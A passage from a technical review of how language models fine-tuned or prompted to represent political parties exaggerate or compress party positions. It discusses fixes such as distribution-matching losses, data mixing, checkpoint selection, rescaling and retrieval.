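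*Amplification* is the shift from fine-tuning minus the shift from putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to keep the same perspective "across all topics", so the comparison didn't favour fine-tuning. The table gives results for selected subjects, with averages calculated from the published figures for all ten.

| Training answers | Subject | Shift after fine-tuning | Shift with five examples | Amplification |
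|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | −0.42 |
| Right-leaning | Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Right-leaning | Average of ten | −0.205 | −0.011 | −0.194 |
| Left-leaning | Criminal justice | +0.18 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| Left-leaning | History before 1900 | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Left-leaning | Average of ten | +0.195 | +0.152 | +0.043 |

Prompting reproduced most of the left-leaning shift from fine-tuning but almost none of the right-leaning shift. This is likely because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few left-leaning examples reinforce that lean, while five right-leaning examples don't override it outside economics. A developer who uses prompting to preview a right-wing party model could therefore badly underestimate how far fine-tuning will shift its positions.

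The two fine-tuned models moved about equally far from the original model, which averaged about 0.58, slightly left of the neutral score of 0.5. The right-leaning model therefore ended near 0.38 and the left-leaning one near 0.78, more than twice as far from neutral. The measured size of a shift also depends on the judge. The right-leaning model's average shift was −0.14 with GPT-4o as judge and −0.21 with Claude Sonnet 5, although the judges nearly always agreed on the direction.

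The music results are the clearest sign of a learned stereotype. On the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting questionnaire, the country-music model's answers matched those of the far-right AfD more than any other party's, at 88.8%, up from 24.2% before training. A taste for country music doesn't imply any position on German policy, although some of the training answers did contain conservative hints, such as praise for songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy". Six language models from different companies labeled the music answers and other test options without seeing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones 92% of the time. This shows that language models widely share the association, but not how often it holds among real listeners.

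Part of the effect probably comes from associations between words rather than from a coherent ideology. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a drink, the right-leaning economics model chose "right", "clockwise" or a similar option 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-leaning model. Conservative views would not explain a preference for stirring clockwise. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an identity from its training data, but they do not commit to an explanation.

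### Extremity scores and the balanced control

Graham and colleagues tested for extreme answers with 85 prompts designed to elicit far-right views and 85 designed to elicit far-left ones. A judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The researchers later repeated the right-wing test with five answers per prompt instead of three. The table shows the repeated scores converted to the same scale.

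| Model | Right-wing prompts | Right-wing prompts, repeated | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Scientific food-safety answers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

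The balanced economics model complicates the result because, in the first test, it scored exactly as high on right-wing prompts as the right-leaning model. That test therefore gave no evidence that right-leaning content caused the increase. When the test was repeated, the balanced model scored 0.29 and the right-leaning model 0.40, but the balanced model's increase over the original model was still more than half as large as the right-leaning model's. The right-leaning model was also almost as extreme as the left-leaning one on left-wing prompts, which suggests that some of the training weakened the model's resistance to provocation in general.

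The scoring rules may explain part of the balanced model's increase. The judge rated how firmly a model resisted an extreme idea, and a neutral reply or an unexplained refusal scored 0.4 to 0.6. A dry academic answer could therefore raise the score without endorsing anything. The country-music model's score of 0.65 is above that range, so the scoring rules explain it less easily.

Some answers were plainly extreme. When asked about Jewish people, the country-music model repeated an antisemitic claim about their power in Congress. Other answers are weaker evidence of extreme positions. For example, the left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it, but the prompt had asked for the strongest case for violent revolution.

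Graham and colleagues also trained models on business, workplace and think-tank texts. Practical finance answers produced about three quarters of the shift that academic economics answers did, and progressive workplace advice produced 90% of the left-leaning shift. Published explanations from conservative think tanks shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and those from progressive think tanks shifted it by +0.11. The researchers used no AI to write or rephrase these explanations, so the effect doesn't depend on machine-written training data. The effect weakened when they mixed general data into the economics sets.

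### The replication on Gemma 3

When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B using LoRA, the shifts were much smaller.

| Gemma 3 model | Average score (0 = right, 1 = left) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.582 | – |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.543 | −0.039 |
| Balanced economics | 0.521 | −0.060 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.668 | +0.087 |
| Country music | 0.543 | −0.038 |
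| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.606 | +0.024 |

Training on balanced answers moved Gemma further right than training on right-leaning answers did, so the rightward shift on this test can't be credited to right-wing content. All three models that moved right stayed left of the neutral score, which means they became more moderate. Only the left-leaning training clearly moved Gemma further from neutral.

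A test with two fixed options supports the original interpretation better. Training on right-leaning economics lowered Gemma's share of left-leaning choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for training on the balanced answers. Graham and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the order of the options for Gemma, which matters because order had inflated the same result for GPT-4.1.

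The main danger for a party model is on subjects that its training data doesn't cover. A model tuned on the economic speeches of a party that favours both low taxes and lenient drug laws could be accurate about taxes but far too conservative about drugs.

### Evidence that models make positions too moderate

The opposite error, placing positions too close to the centre, is well documented. In *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1 and Llama 3, place election manifestos from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States on a left–right scale. On average, the models rated left-wing and right-wing manifestos as 73.64% less extreme than the Manifesto Project's coders did. At that average, the models would place a manifesto about 10.5 points from the centre if the coders had placed it 40 points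 away.

The task differs from role-play because the model judges a text instead of answering for a party. Most of any manifesto is uncontroversial promises, so a cautious reader may place the whole document near the middle. The models are also old, and the measured compression depends on how the researchers match the two scales. But a compression of nearly three quarters is too large to dismiss as a scoring detail, and it is a reason not to use a language model to judge how extreme a party model's speeches are.

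Models role-playing voters can also be too moderate. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used data from 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians who chose between pairs of policy proposals. Models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families received each person's profile and chose between the same pairs. On a common map of the real and simulated people, the simulated positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the real variance in the main comparisons, so their spread was at most about a third as wide as the real one.

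The left and right were also too close together. The distance between them was 18% to 36% of the human distance in France and 4% to 11% in Brazil, although these estimates varied with the random starting point of the mapping program. In Chile, Qwen3 32B came closest among the illustrated models, at 59% of the human distance.

The prompts stated each person's politics only as a number on a left–right scale, without saying which end was which. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" in the local language, Qwen3 32B changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of its choices. In Chile, the correlation between the real and simulated political divisions went from −0.44 to 0.41. Without the labels, the model had apparently reversed the scale. The labels corrected the direction but didn't restore the missing variety, and in Chile they reduced it further.

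Inconsistent answers may explain some of this compression. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices in the main experiments. If a preference for the first or second option decides many choices, left-wing and right-wing personas will make the same choices more often.

Long conversations can weaken a role too. An early study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, mostly using a version of GPT-3.5. The characters debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10 throughout. A third participant, told only "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

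The default participant hardly changed its ratings, while the partisans moved their ratings towards it, mostly in the first round. The partisans moved the same way even when the default participant was absent from the debate. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate as they talked, although like-minded people often push one another towards stronger views.

Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers the model had written in a partisan role. The characters it played in debates then moved towards the newly trained view, although their descriptions had not changed. This is good evidence that the model's default view pulls any role it plays towards it. A left-leaning model could therefore move a conservative character towards the centre and a mildly progressive one further left.

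### Parties whose texts models predict less well

A model may know one party's language much better than another's. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text t of L tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L),

where P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, whose findings on instruction tuning came up earlier, covers ten models and texts in 37 languages. The study measured manifestos with a similar score that adjusts for the number of characters. In each of ten languages, it ranked five families of parties, giving 4 points to the best predicted and 0 to the worst. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.

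Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points, depending on the model. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 and came last in most languages. Llama 3.1 70B was no more even-handed than the 8B version.

Radicalism alone doesn't explain the pattern. In translated speeches from the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.8 for the centre-right EPP and 17.9 for the Eurosceptic EFD group, but 21.0 for the Greens. Unusual subjects and vocabulary can also make a text harder to predict.

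A model that predicts a party's positions poorly may either understate or overstate them. If it has little reliable knowledge of the party, it might fall back on its moderate default or on a stereotype it learned from the party's opponents, so a larger error in either direction is more likely.

Simulated politicians also match their real counterparts better for some parties than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares simulated Swiss lawmakers' ratings of party press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' real speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for Social Democrats and 0.54 for Greens. Unequal training data could explain the gap, but so could differences between the parties themselves.

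### When to expect each error

Overstatement is most likely when a prompt names a well-known party and asks a direct policy question, because the label calls up a clear stereotype and the question offers little to correct it. This is consistent with the five-position experiment, in which prompting alone produced overstatement. Adding a person's political posts can strengthen the effect, especially if the posts leave out the rest of that person's life.

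Understatement is more likely when the prompt describes someone's politics vaguely, when the model has to judge a long text, or when a conversation lasts many turns. It is also likely when a fine-tuned model gets no reminder of its role and its training hasn't fully replaced its default. This may be why the tuned models in the five-position experiment, which answered without a party label, were more often too moderate than too extreme.

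When a model is fine-tuned on a narrow subject, its error depends on the question. The training text largely determines answers within that subject. On other subjects, the model relies more on what it associates with such text, so errors should be largest where a party's positions differ from its stereotype. Fine-tuning on the same right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 past the centre but left Gemma short of it, which shows that the outcome also depends on the starting model.

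The country may also matter. Most of the evidence for exaggerated party differences comes from the United States, where prompts can use two familiar party labels, while the simulated Chileans, French and Brazilians were too alike. But the prompts for those three countries used a number instead of a party name. Researchers can't tell whether the political system or the prompt's wording made the difference until they run the same models with party labels in several countries.

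## Correcting positions by retraining

Retraining a party model starts with checking the data. If the training texts are more extreme than the people the model should represent, a better training method will only reproduce the exaggeration more exactly. Once the data is right, a developer can change the loss, add general text and choose when to stop training. Any of these steps can overcorrect the model, so the developer has to measure the error again after each one.

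### Matching the data to the reference group

A developer who wants a model of a party's voters but has only its candidates' comments can give the comments different weights. On relations with the EU, 51% of the Swiss FDP's candidates gave the most supportive answer, compared with 19% of its voters. If the developer counts each comment by a firm supporter 19/51 = 0.37 times and every other comment 81/49 = 1.65 times, firm supporters account for 19% of the weighted comments, the same as their share of voters.

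Weighting reduces the effective sample size. With weights w, a set of comments is equivalent to about (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted ones, so 100 FDP comments count as 71. The reduction is larger for the Green Liberals, because 85% of their candidates but only 30% of their voters gave the outermost answer. Fifteen of every 100 comments would carry 70% of the weight, and the 100 comments would count as only 30. Weighting also corrects positions only on the questions used to calculate the weights. A candidate who is lukewarm about Europe may still hold firmer views on taxes than most voters do, and weighting cannot add an opinion that no candidate expresses.

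Surveys avoid much of this problem because their organisers have weighted the respondents to represent the population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used such weights when they built SubPOP, a training set of American survey answers. They also included the same number of examples for each of 22 groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and conservatives. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on SubPOP removed 38% to 54% of the avoidable error in each group. They think the equal numbers explain why the gains were so even, but they didn't train a version with unequal numbers.

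The next step is to keep qualified and neutral statements, which developers often discard or rewrite as clear opinions. The model learns from these statements how the party's moderate members talk. However, neutral text can also shift a model's positions. In the economics experiments by Graham and colleagues, balanced answers in an academic style shifted GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, with significant shifts on all ten subjects. Balanced answers in a chatbot's style shifted it by 0.02, and balanced business advice by 0.01. Developers should therefore use neutral statements from the party's own members, in the style the finished model will use, and check their effect separately.

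Finally, the developer can have human coders label each training statement by degree. A training prompt might then read "Answer for a member who would lower the fuel tax slightly" instead of "Answer for the party". When the model is in use, a program picks a degree at random, in proportion to its real share in the party. The model then has to learn only how to express each degree, and the developer controls how common each one is. The method would not work with labels taken from the politician instead of the statement, as in the five-position experiment. Human coding is expensive, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a party model.

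### Training on shares instead of the commonest answer

Let p(a) be the share of a party's voters who choose answer a, and q(a) the probability that the model gives it. Two common losses compare the whole distributions:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

KL divergence = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

The two differ only by a constant that depends on the voters, not the model. Both are lowest when q equals p, so training on either should have the same effect.

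Suppose 15% of a party's voters would abolish the fuel tax (−2), 45% would lower it (−1), 30% would keep it (0) and 10% would raise it a little (+1). The table compares a model that reproduces these shares with one that nearly always answers "lower".

| Model's answers (abolish, lower, keep, raise) | Average position | Loss when trained on the commonest answer | KL divergence from the voters' shares |
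|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 45%, 30%, 10% | −0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | −0.98 | 0.03 | 1.31 |

Training on the share of voters who gave each answer favours the first model, whereas training on only the most common answer favours the second, which almost never gives the answers that 55% of the voters chose and overstates the average position. A developer who has individual answers instead of shares can use ordinary supervised training, because over many respondents the average loss on individual answers approaches the cross-entropy against the shares.

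Suh and colleagues tested this choice on Llama 2 7B. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of the 22 groups on two sets of questions not used in training.

| Training target | Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Commonest answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
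| 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On the Pew questions, training on the most common answer produced only about 15% as much improvement as training on the exact share of each answer. Training on individual answers, sampled in proportion to those shares, worked nearly as well as training on the shares themselves but required up to 100 times as much data.

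Both losses ignore the order of the options. If a model underestimates "lower", the loss is no smaller when the missing probability goes to a neighbouring answer than when it goes to a distant one. Training directly on the Wasserstein distance takes the order into account, but when Suh and colleagues tried it, the resulting distances were about the same.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, found KL divergence clearly better than a Wasserstein loss, with a similarity to human answers of 0.881 against 0.774 in one test. However, their similarity score ignores the order of the options, which favours KL divergence. Cross-entropy also scored lower than KL divergence, at 0.809. These two losses should be equivalent when the targets are the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers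 set up the comparison.

### SubPOP and its results

SubPOP contains 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the distribution of answers for each of the 22 groups. Each prompt contains a group's name and a question, and the model's probabilities for the answer letters are its predicted shares. Suh and colleagues trained four base models with LoRA and tested them on about 500 contentious questions from other Pew surveys and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

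| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the others. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46%, which is more than these figures support. Assigning every answer the same probability would produce distances of 0.178 and 0.208, so prompting Llama 2 7B was hardly better than assuming equal shares. Resampling the real respondents produced distances of 0.031 and 0.033, which is about the best any model could do. The best fine-tuned model was still about three times that far from the human answers.

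More data would improve the results, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. By extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07 on the Pew questions. There may not be that many suitable survey questions, particularly about a single party.

### Whether the gains carry over

Several of the groups in the test were absent from the training data. SubPOP includes liberals, moderates and conservatives but not people who call themselves very liberal or very conservative. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B still reduced the distance from 0.208 to 0.107 for the very conservative group and from 0.202 to 0.111 for the very liberal group. This suggests that fine-tuning may help even when there is no data on a party's radical wing. But the remaining error could come from overstating or understating these groups'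 positions.

The improvement varied between topics. On questions about trust in science, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell by two thirds, from 0.159 to 0.053. On questions about guns, a topic not listed for the training surveys, it fell by only a quarter, from 0.191 to 0.145.

Cao and colleagues separated new questions from new groups more systematically. They used the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions, and trained seven models from three families on the answers from 46 countries. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A similarity of 1 means identical distributions.

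| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained questions, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| Trained questions, new middle-income countries | 0.657 | 0.890 |
| New questions, trained countries | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| New questions, new middle-income countries | 0.584 | 0.784 |

New questions were much harder for the model than new countries. On new questions, training on the country made no difference. This suggests that for a party model, covering many issues matters more than covering every faction, at least if factions behave like countries.

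Fine-tuning helped across model families, raising the seven models' average similarity from a range of 0.613–0.765 to 0.801–0.826. The choice between base and chat models also mattered less after training than before, though the two studies had different results on which is better. After training, Llama 3 Instruct did slightly better than its base model in Cao and colleagues' tests. In Suh and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B nearly matched the base version on the Pew questions but did worse on the General Social Survey, with a distance of 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the base.

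A smaller average error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned how groups differ. Cao and colleagues repeated their tests with the wrong country in each prompt, and between 47% and 90% of the average improvement remained, depending on the model. Much of what the models had learned was therefore how people in general answer such questions. Suh and colleagues ran a similar test and found better evidence that their model had learned real differences. When they named the wrong education group, the fine-tuned model's error grew with the real disagreement between the two groups, which didn't happen with the untuned model. A developer can run the same check on a party model by swapping the party names.

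The models in Cao and colleagues' study also varied less between countries than the real answers did, even after fine-tuning. Minimizing the loss tends to reduce variation when a model is unsure. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 20% and 60% of a party's voters agreeing with a new statement. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 40%. If the model hedges like this for every party, the parties' predicted positions move closer together and the calibration slope falls below 1. Training on shares to correct overstated differences can therefore leave them understated, particularly on issues missing from the training data.

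### How much data restores the spread

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, examined whether fine-tuning restores disagreement within groups. They compared the chance that two answers from the model are the same with the chance that two people in the group agree. For a model with answer probabilities q(a), the chance of a match is

C = Σ q(a)².

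In the fuel-tax example, two random voters agree with probability 0.15² + 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.325. Two answers from the model whose output is nearly always "lower" agree with probability 0.94. The ratio of the model's probability to the voters' is 2.9, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers were as varied as the voters'.

Skobelev and colleagues trained two Gemma and two Qwen models, each with 2 to 4 billion weights, on individual answers to three surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on less data could make the ratio worse. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 with a small training set before it recovered. A developer who tries to restore a party's spread with only a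 few hundred answers might therefore reduce it further.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two chances of agreement is at most the square root of the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.04, for example, the difference can't exceed 0.2. This is a good theoretical reason to train on the full distribution, because a model that fits it closely enough must also have nearly the right spread.

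A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's positions are correct, because a model that swapped the shares of "abolish" and "raise" would also have a ratio of exactly 1. The experiment also tested the models on the same questions they had trained on, and its groups were based on characteristics such as age and education, not party. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning can restore variety on those questions, but not that a party model would keep it on new ones.

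### Correct answer letters and uncorrected prose

Training on the share of respondents who chose each survey answer changes the probabilities a model gives to answer letters, but many party models have to write speeches or explanations. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the American public's answers to Pew's questions. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's and the public's answer distributions was 0.13 on unseen questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Training on one topic also improved results on almost all the others. For example, training on questions about politics improved results on questions about trust in institutions.

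Jo then asked the original and the tuned model for their thoughts on subjects including the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 free-text answers to each question. The two models' answers showed no discernible difference. This was an informal reading of one very small model's answers, but it suggests that correcting a model's survey answers may not change its free-text answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes a related gap, between the probabilities a model gives to the answers and the distribution it states when asked to describe a group's opinions.

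To correct the positions a model expresses in prose, a developer has to train it on prose. One way is to collect texts for each degree of a position and sample each degree in proportion to its share of survey responses. Training on this sample could also replace or follow preference training, such as the ORPO method used on the Swiss comments, which favours a party's distinctive answers over its typical ones.

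Work on computer programs suggests that fine-tuning can restore variety in longer texts. Skobelev and colleagues trained their four models on human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. On the same problems, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training and from 0.92 to 1.00 afterwards. Political speeches may be harder, because two speeches can differ in every sentence and still take the same position.

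Survey training can also harm other abilities. Jo's model became less accurate on most of the general-knowledge subjects reported, perhaps because training on answer letters made it less certain which letter to choose on any multiple-choice test.

### Mixing in general data

Adding non-political examples is a common way to limit the side effects of fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1, whose opinions on many subjects had shifted after training on economics. They mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. They kept the number of passes through the data the same, so the model trained on each economics answer as many times as before.

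| GPT-4.1 trained on | Average shift without mixing | Average shift with mixing | Subjects with a significant shift after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.02 | 2 of 10 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.10 | 10 of 10 |

Mixing halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one, leaving significant changes only on the environment and on science and technology. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean. They didn't repeat the mixing experiment on Gemma 3, so it isn't clear whether another model would respond the same way.

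On the prompts designed to elicit far-right views, mixing reduced the right-leaning model's extremity score from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues also report that mixing hardly changed the left-leaning model's extremity. But their score for that model without mixing, equivalent to 0.12, matches its result on the far-right prompts, where it wasn't extreme to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't appear to measure how mixing affects far-left answers.

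For calibration, the main weakness of mixing is that it pulls a model towards its original positions rather than the party's. On subjects outside economics, the right-leaning model trained with mixing ended on average only 0.02 to the right of the original GPT-4.1, whose positions lean left. This suits a developer who wanted to change only the model's economics, but it is a serious error if the model is supposed to represent a right-wing party on every subject. Mixing may also weaken the intended economic positions, but the published breakdown doesn't cover them. A developer should try several mixing proportions and measure the positions each time, inside and outside the training topics.

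### Choosing when to stop

Longer training usually moves a model further. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on left-leaning economics, the average shift was 0.073 after four passes through the data and 0.087 after eight. For right-leaning economics, the shifts were −0.035 and −0.039. On questions with two fixed options, the right-leaning model's share of left-leaning choices fell by 12.4 percentage points after four passes and by 17.9 after eight. Halving the rank of the LoRA matrices from 64 to 32 reduced the eight-pass shifts to 0.060 for the left-leaning model and −0.020 for the right-leaning one. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

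Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and have to choose one. Training loss is a poor guide because it usually keeps falling as the model memorises its examples. Validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, detects memorisation. But when the examples are speeches, most of the loss depends on wording, so a model can get better at predicting a party's phrases while its positions become too extreme. Even for survey answers, Skobelev and colleagues warn that their validation loss doesn't directly measure the fit that determines spread, partly because it includes the loss on the marker that ends each answer.

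A developer could choose by calibration slope instead:

1. Divide the issues, not just the questions, into three sets, for training, choosing a checkpoint and final testing. Two differently worded questions about the fuel tax belong in the same set.
2. At each checkpoint, ask the model about the second set for every party and fit its positions against the reference positions.
3. Discard checkpoints with a large average error, a poor match to the spread within parties or many wrong-side answers.
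4. Of the rest, take the one whose slope is closest to 1, and report its results on the third set.

The following invented figures show how the three criteria can disagree.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Validation loss | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.83 | 1.34 |

Selecting a checkpoint by training loss would give the fourth, and selecting by validation loss would give the third. Both checkpoints exaggerate the differences between parties. Selecting by the slope would give the second.

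Slopes based on a few parties and issues are imprecise, so the best of ten checkpoints may have scored well by chance. The final test therefore needs new issues. A slope of 1 also isn't always the most accurate. If a model's best guesses account for 70% of the real variation in positions on new issues, their slope will be about 0.7, because the best guess for an uncertain position is closer to the average. Training further until the slope reaches 1 would make the distances between parties realistic but could increase the errors on individual issues.

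Nobody appears to have tested whether the slope is a better criterion in practice for a politically tuned model. Jo kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Skobelev and colleagues compared models stopped early on validation loss with fully trained ones, and with enough data both had close to the right spread. The choice of checkpoint probably matters most when the dataset is small, as it is for most developers of party models.

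## Correcting positions without retraining

When developers can't retrain a model, or when retraining leaves part of the error, they can still rescale the measured scores, put the party's documented position in the prompt, describe the model's role differently, or alter the model's activations as it writes. All of these methods except rescaling change what the model writes.

### Rescaling the scores

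In the four-party example, the calibration line has a slope of 1.45 and an intercept of −2:

model position = 1.45 × reference position − 2.

Turning the formula around gives the correction:

corrected position = (model position + 2) / 1.45.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference position | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Model's position | 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Corrected position | 2.07 | 3.79 | 6.21 | 7.93 |

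The correction reduces the largest error from 1.5 points to 0.21. That figure overstates the correction's accuracy, because the line is fitted to the same four positions that it corrects. With only two parties, a straight line would pass through both points, so the formula would return both reference positions exactly, even if the model had put the left-wing party on the right.

Rescaling is useful for issues that have no reference position, since a developer who already knows a party's position doesn't need to correct the model's estimate of it. To check that rescaling works on new issues, the developer should fit the line on some of the issues with reference positions and test it on the others.

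The correction may fail that test, because models don't distort differences equally on every issue. In the survey experiment by Suchecki and Florès, Gemini's slopes averaged 1.15. Dividing each slope by that average would leave 1.32 for the effects of immigration and 0.24 for political interest. The model would still exaggerate differences over immigration, and it would understate differences in political interest even more than before.

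Uncertainty in the slope also makes the corrected scores uncertain. In the example, the rightmost party's corrected position ranges from 7.4 to 8.7 across the slope's 95% confidence interval.

Rescaling can't fix the order in which a model places the parties. The model that swapped the two moderate parties placed the four at 2, 6, 4 and 8, with a slope of 0.8. Its corrected positions are 1.25, 6.25, 3.75 and 8.75. The correction leaves the moderate parties swapped and moves the two outer parties, which the model had placed correctly, too far toward the extremes. The method suits models that order the parties correctly but place them at the wrong level, as most of the models Attia and Chudziak tested did.

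Developers can adjust whole distributions of answers as well as averages. Suppose 40% of simulated Republicans strongly oppose a tax, compared with 25% of real ones. The calibration step in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* would move the extra 15 percentage points to the next answer, "oppose", and continue along the scale until every share matched. If each party has its own target shares, this removes any excess gap between the parties. But on one American survey, the correlations between answers about unrelated issues were still 1.21 times as strong as among real people for Qwen3.8 27B and 2.03 times as strong for Gemma 4 26B. The calibration handles one question at a time, so it can't create simulated people who agree with their party on taxes and disagree with it on climate.

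Rescaling the scores doesn't change the text the model writes. If a model writes that a party would abolish the fuel tax, but the corrected score indicates that the party would only lower it, readers of the text still get the wrong position. Rescaling is enough for a researcher who needs only the scores, but not for a voting guide that prints the model's explanations.

### Supplying the party's documented position

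A prompt can state the party's position so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. This worked almost perfectly for Attia and Chudziak, but they supplied the correct answer in the prompt rather than having a program search for it.

A retrieval system splits documents into passages, converts the passages and the question into vectors, and adds the passages closest to the question to the prompt. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses retrieval to read parties' positions from their 2024 manifestos. The prompt tells the model to imagine that it is the party's official director. The model answers 1 if the manifesto supports a proposal, 0 if it opposes it and 2 if the position is unknown. The researchers repeated the process with passages of 750, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens and settled the rare disagreements by reading the passages themselves.

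The "unknown" option is valuable because without it, a model may fill a gap in the manifesto with a stereotype. But a yes or no answer records only a position's direction. To get its strength right, a developer needs a source that states it, such as a questionnaire with graded answers or a manifesto passage that says how far the party would cut a tax. The model shouldn't judge the strength of a whole manifesto, since Caliskan and colleagues found that models rated manifestos as far more moderate than human coders did.

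Adding more text by the person or party doesn't replace stating their position. In Nudo and colleagues' experiment on X, adding users' own posts made several models more partisan than the users were. Nobody appears to have tested whether retrieval makes a party model's speeches express positions at the right strength.

### Warning the model about stereotypes

People sometimes correct a stereotyped judgement once they know what caused it. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, using three changes to the prompt:

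- **Awareness:** The prompt explains the representativeness heuristic before asking the question.
- **Reasoning:** The prompt asks the model to give reasons for its answer.
- **Feedback:** The model sees its first answer and the explanation of the heuristic, then revises the answer.

The table shows the election survey values of κ, the paper's measure of how strongly a model favours a party's most distinctive answer. The value for real voters was 17.8.

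| Model | Original prompt | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

All three prompts brought κ closer to the human value in the four models that started far above it. Jeoung and colleagues write that the original prompt consistently gave the highest κ, but the awareness and feedback prompts raised κ for Llama 3 8B. The feedback prompt lowered Gemini's κ below the human value. Qwen and Llama 3 8B started below that value, so a lower κ is not an improvement for them.

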